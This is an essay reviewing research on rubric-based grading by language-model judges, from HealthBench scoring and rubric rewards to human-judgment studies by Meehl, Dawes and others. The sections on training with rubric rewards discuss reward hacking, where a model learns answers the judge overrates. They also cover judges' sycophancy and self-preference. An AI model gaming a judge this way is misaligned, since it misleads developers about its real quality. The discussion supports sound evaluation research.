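# Do rubrics make language model judgments more honest, or only gameable in a different way?

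## What is a rubric-based judgment, and what would make it honest?

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a piece of work. A teacher marking essays with a rubric, for example, gives points for a clear thesis, evidence and correct citation instead of just writing a single grade at the end. Language models now do much of this kind of marking, because developers produce more model output than people can read. A model used this way is usually called a judge. Developers use judges' verdicts to rank models on public benchmarks. They also use them as rewards in training, so a judge's regular mistakes can end up in the next model's behavior.

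*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) argues that a rubric is more than a longer prompt because it requires design choices that change the result, such as how to weight the criteria and whether to check them together or one at a time. Researchers in educational measurement have studied such choices for human graders for decades, and work on model judges has only begun to draw on that research.

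### Three ways for a model to judge

In a pairwise comparison, the judge is given a question and two answers, and it picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer an overall score, say from 1 to 10. Both formats yield a holistic judgment, which is one overall verdict without separate criteria. With a rubric, the judge marks whether the answer meets each criterion on a list, and a fixed formula turns those marks into a score.

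*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the drawbacks of the two holistic formats, pairwise comparisons and single scores. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs per question and a hundred make 4,950. Single scores avoid that problem, but they can miss small differences between answers and tend to shift when the judge model changes. Comparisons also depend on the order of the answers. When the researchers reversed the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. Those models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the remedy of running every comparison in both orders.

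Any of these formats can include an answer key, which is a reference answer given to the judge. In the same study, GPT-4 judged ten math questions, each with the answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. In at least one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the wrong answer it was judging misled it.

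*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality on a scale, from atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Many systems put each criterion to the judge in a separate call to limit the halo effect, in which an overall impression pulls the scores on separate criteria together. This takes more computation, since a panel of three judges with eleven criteria needs 33 calls to grade one answer.

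### From general principles to question-specific lists

Researchers were training language models with written criteria before the term "rubric" was common in the field. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had a model choose the better of two answers to a harmful request according to a principle in plain English, then trained a second model on those choices to supply the reward. They used about ten principles for all conversations and described the way they chose them as "fairly ad hoc". Model judges in 2023 worked from even less written guidance. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's holistic verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another, and this result did much to gain acceptance for model judges.

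*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) broke a policy on how a model should refuse requests into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether a refusal contains judgmental language, and fitted a safety reward to the answers. By 2025 researchers were using a separate rubric for each question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model draft 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer, reasoning that generic criteria such as "response is concise" miss what a particular question requires.

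### HealthBench

The best-known rubric benchmark is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a user message that the model under test must answer. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models generated most of the conversations and that 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Dissecting HealthBench* reports that the physicians were in 60 countries.

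Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of them. An answer earns 7 points if it "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. In the paper's 3,474 conversations with a graded answer, about 70% of the criteria described something to include and 30% something to avoid. Every criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Google's AI Overviews, graded this way in the paper, earned 38% of the available points overall, but 54% on accuracy and 22% on completeness, so much of the shortfall came from what they left out.

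GPT-4.1 grades each criterion as met or not met. To check its grading, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on the same kind of item. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians and find that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. In a sample of 3,000 graded examples, Agnoli and colleagues measured GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians at 0.707 and the physicians' agreement with one another at 0.681, so GPT-4.1 does about as well as another physician would. The measure, macro-F1, averages performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a grader cannot score well by calling everything met. These results are decent evidence that GPT-4.1 interprets a criterion as a doctor would, but they don't show whether the list of criteria includes everything a doctor would care about.

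A successor, HealthBench Professional, covers 525 clinician cases. It adjusts its score for length because response length can influence automated evaluations, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes.

### From verdicts to a score

A common way to combine the verdicts is the one that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give for training:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for positive criteria met} + \text{points for negative criteria avoided}}{\text{sum of the absolute values of all weights}}$$

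Suppose a rubric has four criteria with weights +5, +3, +2 and −4. An answer meets the first and third, misses the second, and avoids the error that the fourth describes. It earns 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 points out of 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 14, a score of about 0.79.

HealthBench's own rule is slightly different. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains that the benchmark adds the weights of all criteria that apply to the answer, including penalties, divides the total by the sum of the positive weights alone, and raises any negative result to zero. An answer therefore loses points for making an error but gains none for avoiding it.

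| Answer | Dividing by all weights | HealthBench's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Meets +5 and +2, avoids the error | 11/14 ≈ 0.79 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Meets +5 and +2, commits the error | 7/14 = 0.50 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| Blank page | 4/14 ≈ 0.29 | 0/10 = 0 |

The two rules produce quite different numbers, but they rank answers to the same question almost identically because both start from the same net total of points and only shift and stretch the scale. The rankings differ at the bottom, where HealthBench scores every negative total as 0. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a medical assistant, describe such a case from their own product. A clinician asks about a hemophilia patient who keeps bleeding after treatment. The assistant's answer mentioned fluid resuscitation (+7) but gave no dose for the clotting factor (+8, not earned) and never told the clinician to call for emergency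 help. That last omission counts twice, as a missed +10 and an incurred −10. The net total is −3 out of 25, which HealthBench's rule turns into 0, while dividing by all weights gives 7/35, or 0.20.

Under either rule, good points can offset bad ones. An answer with one dangerous recommendation and many useful remarks may outscore a safe, short one, unless whoever set the weights made the penalty large enough.

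### From a score to a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a number that is higher for better behavior. In mathematics or programming, that number can come from checking the final answer or running a test suite. A question about chest pain has no such check, but a rubric score can be used instead. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model this way on about 20,000 questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer against that question's rubric. An algorithm called GRPO then adjusted the model to make answers that scored high relative to their group more likely and those that scored low less likely.

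They tried two ways of scoring. In "explicit aggregation" the judge checks each criterion and a formula adds the points, as above. In "implicit aggregation" the judge reads the whole list and returns one rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version did better overall in their experiments, but it gives up part of what a rubric is for, because nobody can trace the rating back to particular criteria. A judge with a rubric in its prompt may still be making a nearly holistic judgment.

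A rubric-based reward is a stand-in for the quality the rubric's author had in mind. Training favors whatever the particular judge accepts as meeting the rubric, and Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this may differ from the intended quality. Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises while the model moves away from what the reward was meant to represent.

### What "honest" can mean

Calling a judge "honest" describes its verdicts, not its motives. People use the word for at least four properties and often don't distinguish between them.

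The plainest sense of honesty is accuracy, which means the judge marks good work as good and bad work as bad. A second is fidelity to the criteria, which means the verdict actually follows from the list the judge received. A third is impartiality, which means the judge gives the same verdict whoever wrote the work and whatever the user hopes to hear. Judges typically fail at this through agreement bias (approving what they are shown more often than the work deserves), sycophancy (endorsing a user's claim or self-assessment that calls for correction) and self-preference (overrating their own output or their model family's). The last is robustness, which means verdicts stay informative once someone optimises against them.

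A rubric may improve one of these without improving another. The clearest demonstration concerns fidelity and accuracy. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers to medical questions, planted a single clinical error in each, and graded the original and altered versions against the benchmark's own rubric. In one example, a hundredfold error in a drug dose left the score almost unchanged. The grader need not have misread anything, because if no criterion mentions the dose, a grader that sticks to the criteria can't deduct points for getting it wrong. Twelve clinical reviewers looked at a sample of 117 pairs, with two reviewers per pair, and in 80% of their reviews they concluded that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or management. Rubrics did catch errors when a criterion checked the fact that was wrong.

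A judge can also be accurate without being faithful, if it recognizes a good answer at a glance and then fills in the rubric to match. Reading its explanations does not show whether this happened. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a model's stated reasons are rationalizations after the fact.

Impartiality is hard to measure because a judge that favors its own answers may have written better ones. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor its own answers, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favored some rival models. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the models were biased toward their own answers.

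Robustness is different because no test on a fixed set of answers can establish it. A judge that errs on one answer in twenty does very well on a benchmark, but training pushes a model toward answers that score well, including those the judge overrates. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two causes of failure. The judge that supplies the reward may mark criteria as met when stronger judges would not, or the rubric may omit something important, so that even a judge that applies it perfectly rewards the wrong answer. A better judge helps with the first problem but does little about the second.

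### Agreement is not correctness

Most published evidence on judges measures reliability, which is whether a judge repeats its verdict on a second run or whether several judges agree. Validity is whether the verdicts measure what they are supposed to. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a thermometer welded to a fixed reading, which is consistent but useless.

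They also measured the gap by having seven judges rate whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. When an edit changed only the wording, the verdict stayed the same, as it should have, 94.5% of the time. When a small edit made a claim overreach, according to human annotators, the verdict should have changed, but it did so 31.9% of the time. Reporting only the first figure would have made the judges look reliable. Verdicts changed more often when an edit made a claim cover more cases ("in this basin" becoming "in all basins") than when it only made the claim more confident. The edits were deliberately minimal and tested one difficult criterion, so 31.9% is not an estimate of how judges perform on ordinary work.

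Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found the same discrepancy in a survey of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 on repeatability while consistently and strongly favoring one position in a comparison. Qwen's preference was 19 percentage points away from an even split.

Agreement among experts has the same limit, even when the experts wrote the rubric. For *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 yes-or-no criteria per case, Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases and had other physicians grade the answers. The physicians who answered met 10.2 of the 30 criteria on average. Most of them were residents, and busy doctors write briefly, so the low score does not prove the criteria wrong. A model that meets 15 criteria covers more of the list than these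 physicians typically did, but the count does not show whether its answer is better.

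## How much has structure improved human judgment, and why?

Psychologists have compared structured with unstructured human judgment since the 1920s. Structured judgment usually does better, though often by less than its advocates suggest. Most of the strongest evidence is about predictions, such as whether a parolee will offend again, what grades a student will earn, or which applicant will do well in a job. Prediction is easier to study than grading because researchers can eventually check predictions against what happened. No later outcome shows whether an essay's grade was right, so researchers who study marking mostly measure whether graders agree with one another.

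### Combining information by formula

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each one, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offenses, and counted how many were favorable. This was in effect a rubric with 21 yes-or-no criteria of equal weight. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a forecast for every one.

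The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 comparisons of clinical and statistical judgment in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical judgment, a person weighs the evidence in their head, while in statistical (or mechanical) judgment, a formula combines it in the same way for every case. Meehl scored one study as a win for the clinicians, but a later correction turned it into a tie, so the formula equalled or beat the clinicians every time.

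*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the much larger literature that followed and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl report that, in the same 136 studies, the formula clearly won in 64, the clinicians clearly won in 8, and accuracy was roughly equal in the other 64. A clear win meant a difference about as large as 60% of cases right versus 50%. The formula therefore brought no real gain in accuracy in about half of the studies, although it was cheaper and the clinicians usually had extra information. The eight exceptions had no field or type of expert in common, and training and experience did little to close the gap between clinicians and formulas.

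Hiring and admissions are closer to judging with a rubric, because an assessor must combine several scores for each person into one. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues gathered 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts had at least roughly the same information as the formula. For job performance, the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfect prediction, averaged 0.44 for the formulas and 0.28 for the experts. For students' grades, it was 0.58 for the formulas and 0.48 for the experts. For a mixed group of other academic outcomes, such as completing a degree, the two were practically equal at 0.47 and 0.46, though the experts' figure comes from only 161 students. A formula can look better than it is if researchers fit its weights to a small sample. Under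 the strictest adjustment for this, the formulas no longer did better than the experts on two of the outcomes, but the experts did not do better than the formulas on any.

The formula does not need optimized weights, as Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). One version weighted every item equally. In another, Dawes and a colleague drew the weights at random but kept their signs correct, so that a better test score always counted in an applicant's favor. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

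| Task | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois graduate students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses, under a rule the experimenters set | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

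The 0.19 is shaky because it comes from only 23 students, but the pattern holds without it. Random weights do so well because a total depends little on the exact weights, provided that the measures are on a common scale and aren't negatively correlated. Even if X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. This suggests that the choice of criteria in a rubric matters much more than whether one of them is worth 5 points or 7. But the result concerns how well a formula ranks cases overall, not how well it handles the rare answer with a single fatal error.

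Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look for and recording it, but bad at combining what they record. His best example is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded their features, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features coded by the same doctors did.

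### Interviews

Interviewers gather evidence as well as weigh it, so structure could improve both steps. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every applicant the same questions and scores the answers against a set standard, while in an unstructured one the interviewer can ask anything. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, estimated that structured interviews correlate 0.42 with job performance and unstructured ones 0.19. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in performance that each accounts for, about 18% and 4%.

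Psychologists had cited higher figures, 0.51 and 0.38, since 1998. Employers see only the performance of the people they hired, who differ less from one another than the applicants did, and this lowers the correlation. Researchers had corrected for this effect by taking a large adjustment from studies of applicants and applying it to every study, including the many studies of existing employees, where the effect is usually small.

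The size of the gap is less certain than the two averages suggest, because they combine two meta-analyses with very different results. With the new corrections, the 1994 analysis gives 0.37 for structured and 0.27 for unstructured interviews, while the 2014 analysis gives 0.45 and 0.18. Both also compare interviews from different studies, in different jobs. In a follow-up article, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues observe that the best predictors, such as structured interviews and job knowledge tests, tend to be specific to a job, and that the validity of each varies considerably between settings. Some of the apparent benefit of structure may therefore come from asking questions that are specific to the job.

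*Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) gives reasons to doubt that interviewers ignore what is uninformative, as they would need to for weak unstructured interviews to be harmless. It recounts a case from 1979, when Texas lawmakers made a medical school in Houston admit 50 applicants it had rejected largely because of unstructured interviews. After medical school and one further year of training, those students had done about as well as the ones the school originally chose.

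In one experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and predicted that student's grade average for a semester. The interviewers knew the student's earlier average, and the experimenters had told them it was the best statistical predictor available. Most of them also predicted the average of a student they had not met, using background information alone. Predictions made after an interview correlated 0.31 with the actual grades, while those made without one correlated 0.61. Using the earlier average as the prediction would have given a correlation of 0.65.

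In one group, the interviewees secretly gave random answers for half of the interview, using a code based on the first letters of the last two words in each question. The interviewers still completed all of these interviews. They rated the information slightly more useful than the other interviewers did, though the difference could have been due to chance.

The harm to accuracy did not recur in a second experiment, where 64 students watched recorded interviews. Their predictions correlated 0.28 with grades after a recording and 0.26 without one. When the researchers told viewers that half of the recordings contained random answers, they still took 19 of the 32 random ones for genuine. With both experiments combined, predictions were better without an interview, but only 13 interviewees took part. Dana and colleagues have stronger evidence for the illusion, which appeared in both experiments,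 than for the harm to accuracy.

### Grading

Graders of written work disagree a lot when they have no common scheme. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 markers graded each script on an 18-point scale, and the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. These markers had the model solution but no point scheme, so the solution alone was not enough to make their grades agree closely.

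In *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (2007), Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make grading more reliable, especially when they score separate criteria, fit the specific task, and come with sample answers or training for the graders. They did not find that a rubric makes grading valid by itself. Nagl adds that graders who share a rubric still differ in severity and interpret the same criterion differently. Exam boards with a lot at stake therefore also have graders practice on common scripts, include scripts with known scores to detect graders whose standards are drifting, and have two people grade each script.

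The best experiment on bias is David Quinn's *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation* (2020). Quinn had 1,549 teachers rate a short piece of writing by a second-grader. The text was the same for everyone, except that the writer's brother was named Dashawn in one version and Connor in the other, to suggest a Black or a white author. Teachers rated the text lower when the author seemed to be Black if they used a vague scale from below to above grade level. Quinn found no evidence of a difference when they used a rubric that described how fully the writer recounted an event.

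This doesn't prove that the rubric removed the bias entirely, since an experiment can miss a small effect. The rubric also gave teachers a narrower question, whether the text recounts an event in detail, which they can check on the page. To decide whether a text is "at grade level", they have to imagine what children of that age usually write, and their expectations about a particular child can influence their judgment.

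### Why structure helps

When every candidate answers the same questions, a judge has less freedom to decide afterwards what counted. Unstructured interviewers can follow up a first impression with questions that confirm it, and Dana and colleagues think this is how people turn random answers into a coherent story. Fixed criteria limit that freedom only if they are set before the judge has a favorite, because people who already have one tend to adjust the criteria to fit.

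Structure can also make people judge the parts before the whole, so that one strong impression does not decide everything. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), the psychologist Edward Thorndike described this problem in army officers' ratings of their men for physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings correlated more highly, and more evenly, than the qualities themselves plausibly could. In one set, physique correlated 0.31 with intelligence and 0.39 with leadership. Thorndike concluded that officers formed a general opinion of a man and let it influence every rating, an effect he called the halo.

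The officers were already giving separate ratings, so a form with separate boxes is not enough to prevent a halo effect. The judgments themselves have to be made separately. A grader can mark the first question on every script before turning to the second, or different people can judge different things. Dawes describes a 1970s dispute over whether the Denver police should switch to hollow-point bullets. Each side had recruited ballistics experts to argue for its choice. Two psychologists, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, divided the question into parts. Policymakers named the factors that mattered to them, which were stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated each bullet on those factors, and the ratings were combined with equal weights. The city accepted the resulting choice, a bullet with more stopping power than the old one and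 a lower risk of injury. The method depends on experts rating honestly, and experts working for one side of a court case tend to score even structured assessments in that side's favor.

Fixed weights remove inconsistency. Kuncel and colleagues explain that an assessor may weigh past achievements heavily for one candidate and lightly for the next. Earlier research found that such exceptions add almost nothing to the accuracy of predictions, which suggests that they reflect little real insight. Even a formula fitted to an expert's own judgments is usually more accurate than the expert. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who diagnosed patients from a personality test, and 26 of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. Because each formula was derived entirely from the psychologist's judgments, its only advantage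 was that it applied the same weights every time.

### What averaging removes

Splitting a judgment into criteria also averages out error. Suppose a judge scores K criteria, the error in each score has variance s² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and the errors on any two criteria have correlation r. The variance of the sum is then Ks² for the individual errors plus K(K − 1)rs² for the pairs. Dividing by K² gives the variance of the mean:

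$$\text{variance of the mean} = \frac{s^2\,(1 + (K-1)\,r)}{K}$$

If the errors on ten criteria are unrelated, r is 0 and the variance of their average is 0.1s², a tenth of the variance of a single score. If r is 0.5, the variance is s²(1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 0.55s². Adding more criteria then hardly helps, since even a hundred only reduce it to 0.505s², and no number can reduce it below 0.5s². A halo effect raises r, which reduces the benefit of averaging.

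Adding criteria makes the score steadier, but it does not reduce a bias that all the criteria share. If a grader likes the handwriting and gives half a point too much on each of ten criteria, the total is five points too high and the mean is still half a point too high.

The same arithmetic applies to averaging over graders, as the law professors' grades show. With a reliability of 0.58, about 42% of the variance in one professor's grades was specific to that professor or due to chance. Averaging 17 professors divides this part by 17, leaving about 2.5%, and 0.58/(0.58 + 0.025) is 0.96, the reliability Nagl gives for the mean of all 17. But the calculation counts everything the professors had in common as agreement, including any shared prejudice. Research that Nagl cites found that grades rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. If all 17 professors favored long answers, averaging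 would not reduce that bias, and the reliability would still be 0.96.

### Where holistic judgment does well

Spelling out reasons can make people's judgment worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who just rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. The average was 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. In a second experiment, students chose among college courses. Some analyzed their reasons first, and others evaluated every attribute of every course, which is a bit like filling in a rubric. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler thought that analyzing reasons drew students' attention to the wrong features, and that evaluating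 every attribute made the courses seem more alike.

These experiments are a warning, but the students still combined everything in their heads, whereas Burgess and Dawes used arithmetic for that step. The jam tasters also had to come up with their own criteria on the spot. The results are therefore stronger evidence against asking for reasons before a holistic verdict than against using a checklist with a fixed formula.

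In comparative judgment, human assessors compare pieces of work in pairs without using criteria, and a statistical model turns their decisions into a scale. This avoids differences in severity, because a harsh grader and a lenient one can agree on which of two essays is better. San Verhavert and colleagues analyzed 49 such assessments in *A Meta-Analysis on the Reliability of Comparative Judgement* (2019) and found that 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work were enough for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. A reliability of 0.90 would be a good result for rubric grading too, but reaching it this way takes a great deal of reading. Tom Bramley (2015) showed with simulations that reliability can look high even for random decisions when software picks the pairs according to earlier results, so some published figures are probably too high.

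Nagl cites a study of legal writing in which comparing answers of three quality levels in pairs recovered attorneys' ranking better than rubric scores did. Results like this make it doubtful that explicit criteria are essential. But comparative judgment is still structured, since every assessor answers the same question, several people usually contribute, and a formula combines their judgments.

D. Royce Sadler, who studies assessment in universities, objects in principle to fixed lists of criteria. In *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009), he points out that graders sometimes find a piece of work brilliant when it does only moderately well on each criterion, or mediocre when it does well on all of them. Adding a criterion might fix one such case, but a list that covered everything would be too long to use. Criteria also overlap, so one merit can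 count twice, and some qualities become relevant only when a particular piece of work displays them. Students who know the list can also write to it.

When the total score conflicts with the grader's impression, Sadler takes it as a sign that the list of criteria is incomplete. Meehl's followers would suspect the impression, and they have mostly been right where an outcome could settle the question. But Meehl did allow for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the movies tonight, anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Experts in hiring and admissions see such exceptions too often. By contrast, the errors that Farrow and colleagues planted in medical answers were often real exceptions that the rubric could miss. Sadler's objection is strongest in cases like these, where the missing item is rare, decisive and easy for an expert to recognize.

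### What could carry over to a language model

If a program adds up the verdicts, every answer gets the same weights, whether a person or a model supplied the verdicts. How much this improves judgment depends on how badly the judge combines evidence unaided. People do it badly, which is why even random weights could match them. A model may do it better, in which case a formula would help less. That would fit the training experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, in which a single rating based on the whole rubric worked better overall than adding up the points.

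Fixed questions should help models for much the same reason they help people. A model can base one holistic verdict on accuracy and the next on tone, and a list of criteria leaves less room for that. Quinn's result may also carry over to models, since they learn from human writing and may have picked up the expectations that influenced the teachers. A criterion that the judge can check against the text is therefore probably safer than a vague scale.

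Using one call per criterion keeps a model's judgments more separate than a person's can be, since a human grader who loved the opening paragraph can't forget it before scoring the next criterion. Each call still includes the whole answer, though, so a confident style could influence every score. The calls also share one model's blind spots, whereas seventeen law professors at least have different educations and tastes. In the formula, r may therefore stay well above zero, and any shared bias remains in full.

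Other benefits of structure depend on human limits. Markers get tired, their standards drift over a pile of scripts, and seeing an earlier grade pulls theirs toward it. A model that grades each answer in a fresh prompt carries nothing over from the previous ones, and it sees an earlier grade only if someone includes it, so a rubric has little to fix there. The harm that Wilson and Schooler found may also be specific to people, if it arises because people like a jam for reasons they can't put into words. But models may not be immune, because a model that has to list reasons before its verdict could also settle on the ones that are easiest to state.

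## Does a rubric make a language model's verdicts more accurate and consistent?

A rubric can make a language model's verdicts more accurate and consistent, but the effect depends almost entirely on what the rubric contains. Lin (2026) tested this in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* by removing the grading guidance in stages.

Lin took 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, including short answers, essays and drawings that the models described in words. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each ran at three levels of reasoning effort, making six configurations. Each configuration answered every question, then graded all the answers three times, along with a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers, for a total of 3,456 verdicts. A stronger model had already extracted the grading guidance from the exam boards' documents. This guidance consisted of the official answer,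 where the board published one, and any criteria with their point levels. Lin calls all of it a rubric, although the official answer is an answer key.

Lin measures agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the judges. At 1, it makes no difference who grades, and at 0, the score does not depend on the answer. With the guidance, the correlation was 0.92. Luna's answers gained 0.143 of full marks when it wrote them with more reasoning effort, but more effort from a judge changed its scores by at most 0.006. The most expensive models gave practically the same scores as the cheap ones.

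Lin then had the same judges regrade the answers to twelve questions that had detailed criteria, this time with less guidance. In the table, "spread" is how far apart the judges placed the six models' answers, relative to how far apart they placed them with the full guidance. Each spread is the median for the five questions on which the answers clearly differed.

| Guidance | Intraclass correlation | Change in average score | Spread |
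|---|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 | 68% |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well made the judges more generous and less consistent on some questions. The spread stayed at 108% on a mathematics question and 102% on a civics question, both of which a judge could work out for itself. It fell to between 30% and 36% on questions that a judge could only check against the official answer. Reasoning effort also mattered again, because a judge without the official answer has to answer the question itself before it can grade a response.

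### Work that has no answer key

Lin's experiment shows that criteria add little once a judge has the official answer. It doesn't show that official answers are better than criteria, because Lin did not test criteria without them. The two often contain the same information. For example, a HealthBench criterion that a response should say antibiotics don't treat viral infections is in effect one line of an official answer. Agreement might have been just as high if Lin had kept the criteria and removed the official answers.

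Three of the twelve questions were essays for which the exam boards publish no answer, and these are the closest to the open-ended work that rubrics are usually meant for. We can learn little from them, because the six models' essay scores differed by no more than 0.04 of full marks, whatever guidance the judges had. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have missed differences in the quality of the prose. No human graded any of the answers, so Lin cannot tell which.

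The lack of human graders limits the other results too. The judges got the extremes right, giving the blank sheet zero every time and the official answers 99.0% of full marks on average, but we don't know whether a human examiner would agree with them about the answers in between. Twelve questions is also a small sample, especially since only five of them distinguished between the answers.

An intraclass correlation can also fall either because judges disagree more about each answer or because their marks vary less from one answer to another. On six other questions, whose sources publish no criteria, the correlation was only 0.466, even though the judges disagreed about each answer no more than they did on questions with detailed criteria. It was low because they gave every answer nearly the same mark.

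### Criteria from people and criteria from the judge

Without an answer key, someone has to write the criteria, and for thousands of questions it is cheaper to let the judge write its own. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Annotators wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria for each question without seeing the answers. Each judge picked the better answer with no rubric, with criteria it had written itself, and with the human criteria. The table gives the percentage of correct picks for five of the seven judges.

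| Judge | No rubric | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Guessing would score 50%. Some judges score lower because the researchers deliberately kept difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The gap of 22 to 28 points between the last two columns therefore applies to pairs chosen to fool a judge, and would presumably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

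In one pair, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years and gives no interest rate. The human criteria require the answer to notice the missing rate and ask for it. GPT-5.1's own rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3% to one that asked. GPT-5.1 could surely state that savings depend on an interest rate, but models tend to write criteria about calculating when the question asks for a calculation.

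Extra computation did not improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 48.0% with 4 self-written rubrics to 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two of the human criteria and 58.0% with a full rubric it wrote itself. Five methods for generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion.

Human-written criteria may have an advantage partly because they reflect human taste, and people also decided which answer was better. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that people don't need to write the criteria themselves. The researchers took about 36,600 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, and used a model to propose criteria that would separate the preferred answer from the other. They then learned which criteria to use for each kind of question, looked for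 pairs that the collection still got wrong, and added criteria for those. To judge a new pair, the system picks six criteria from the collection based on the question alone.

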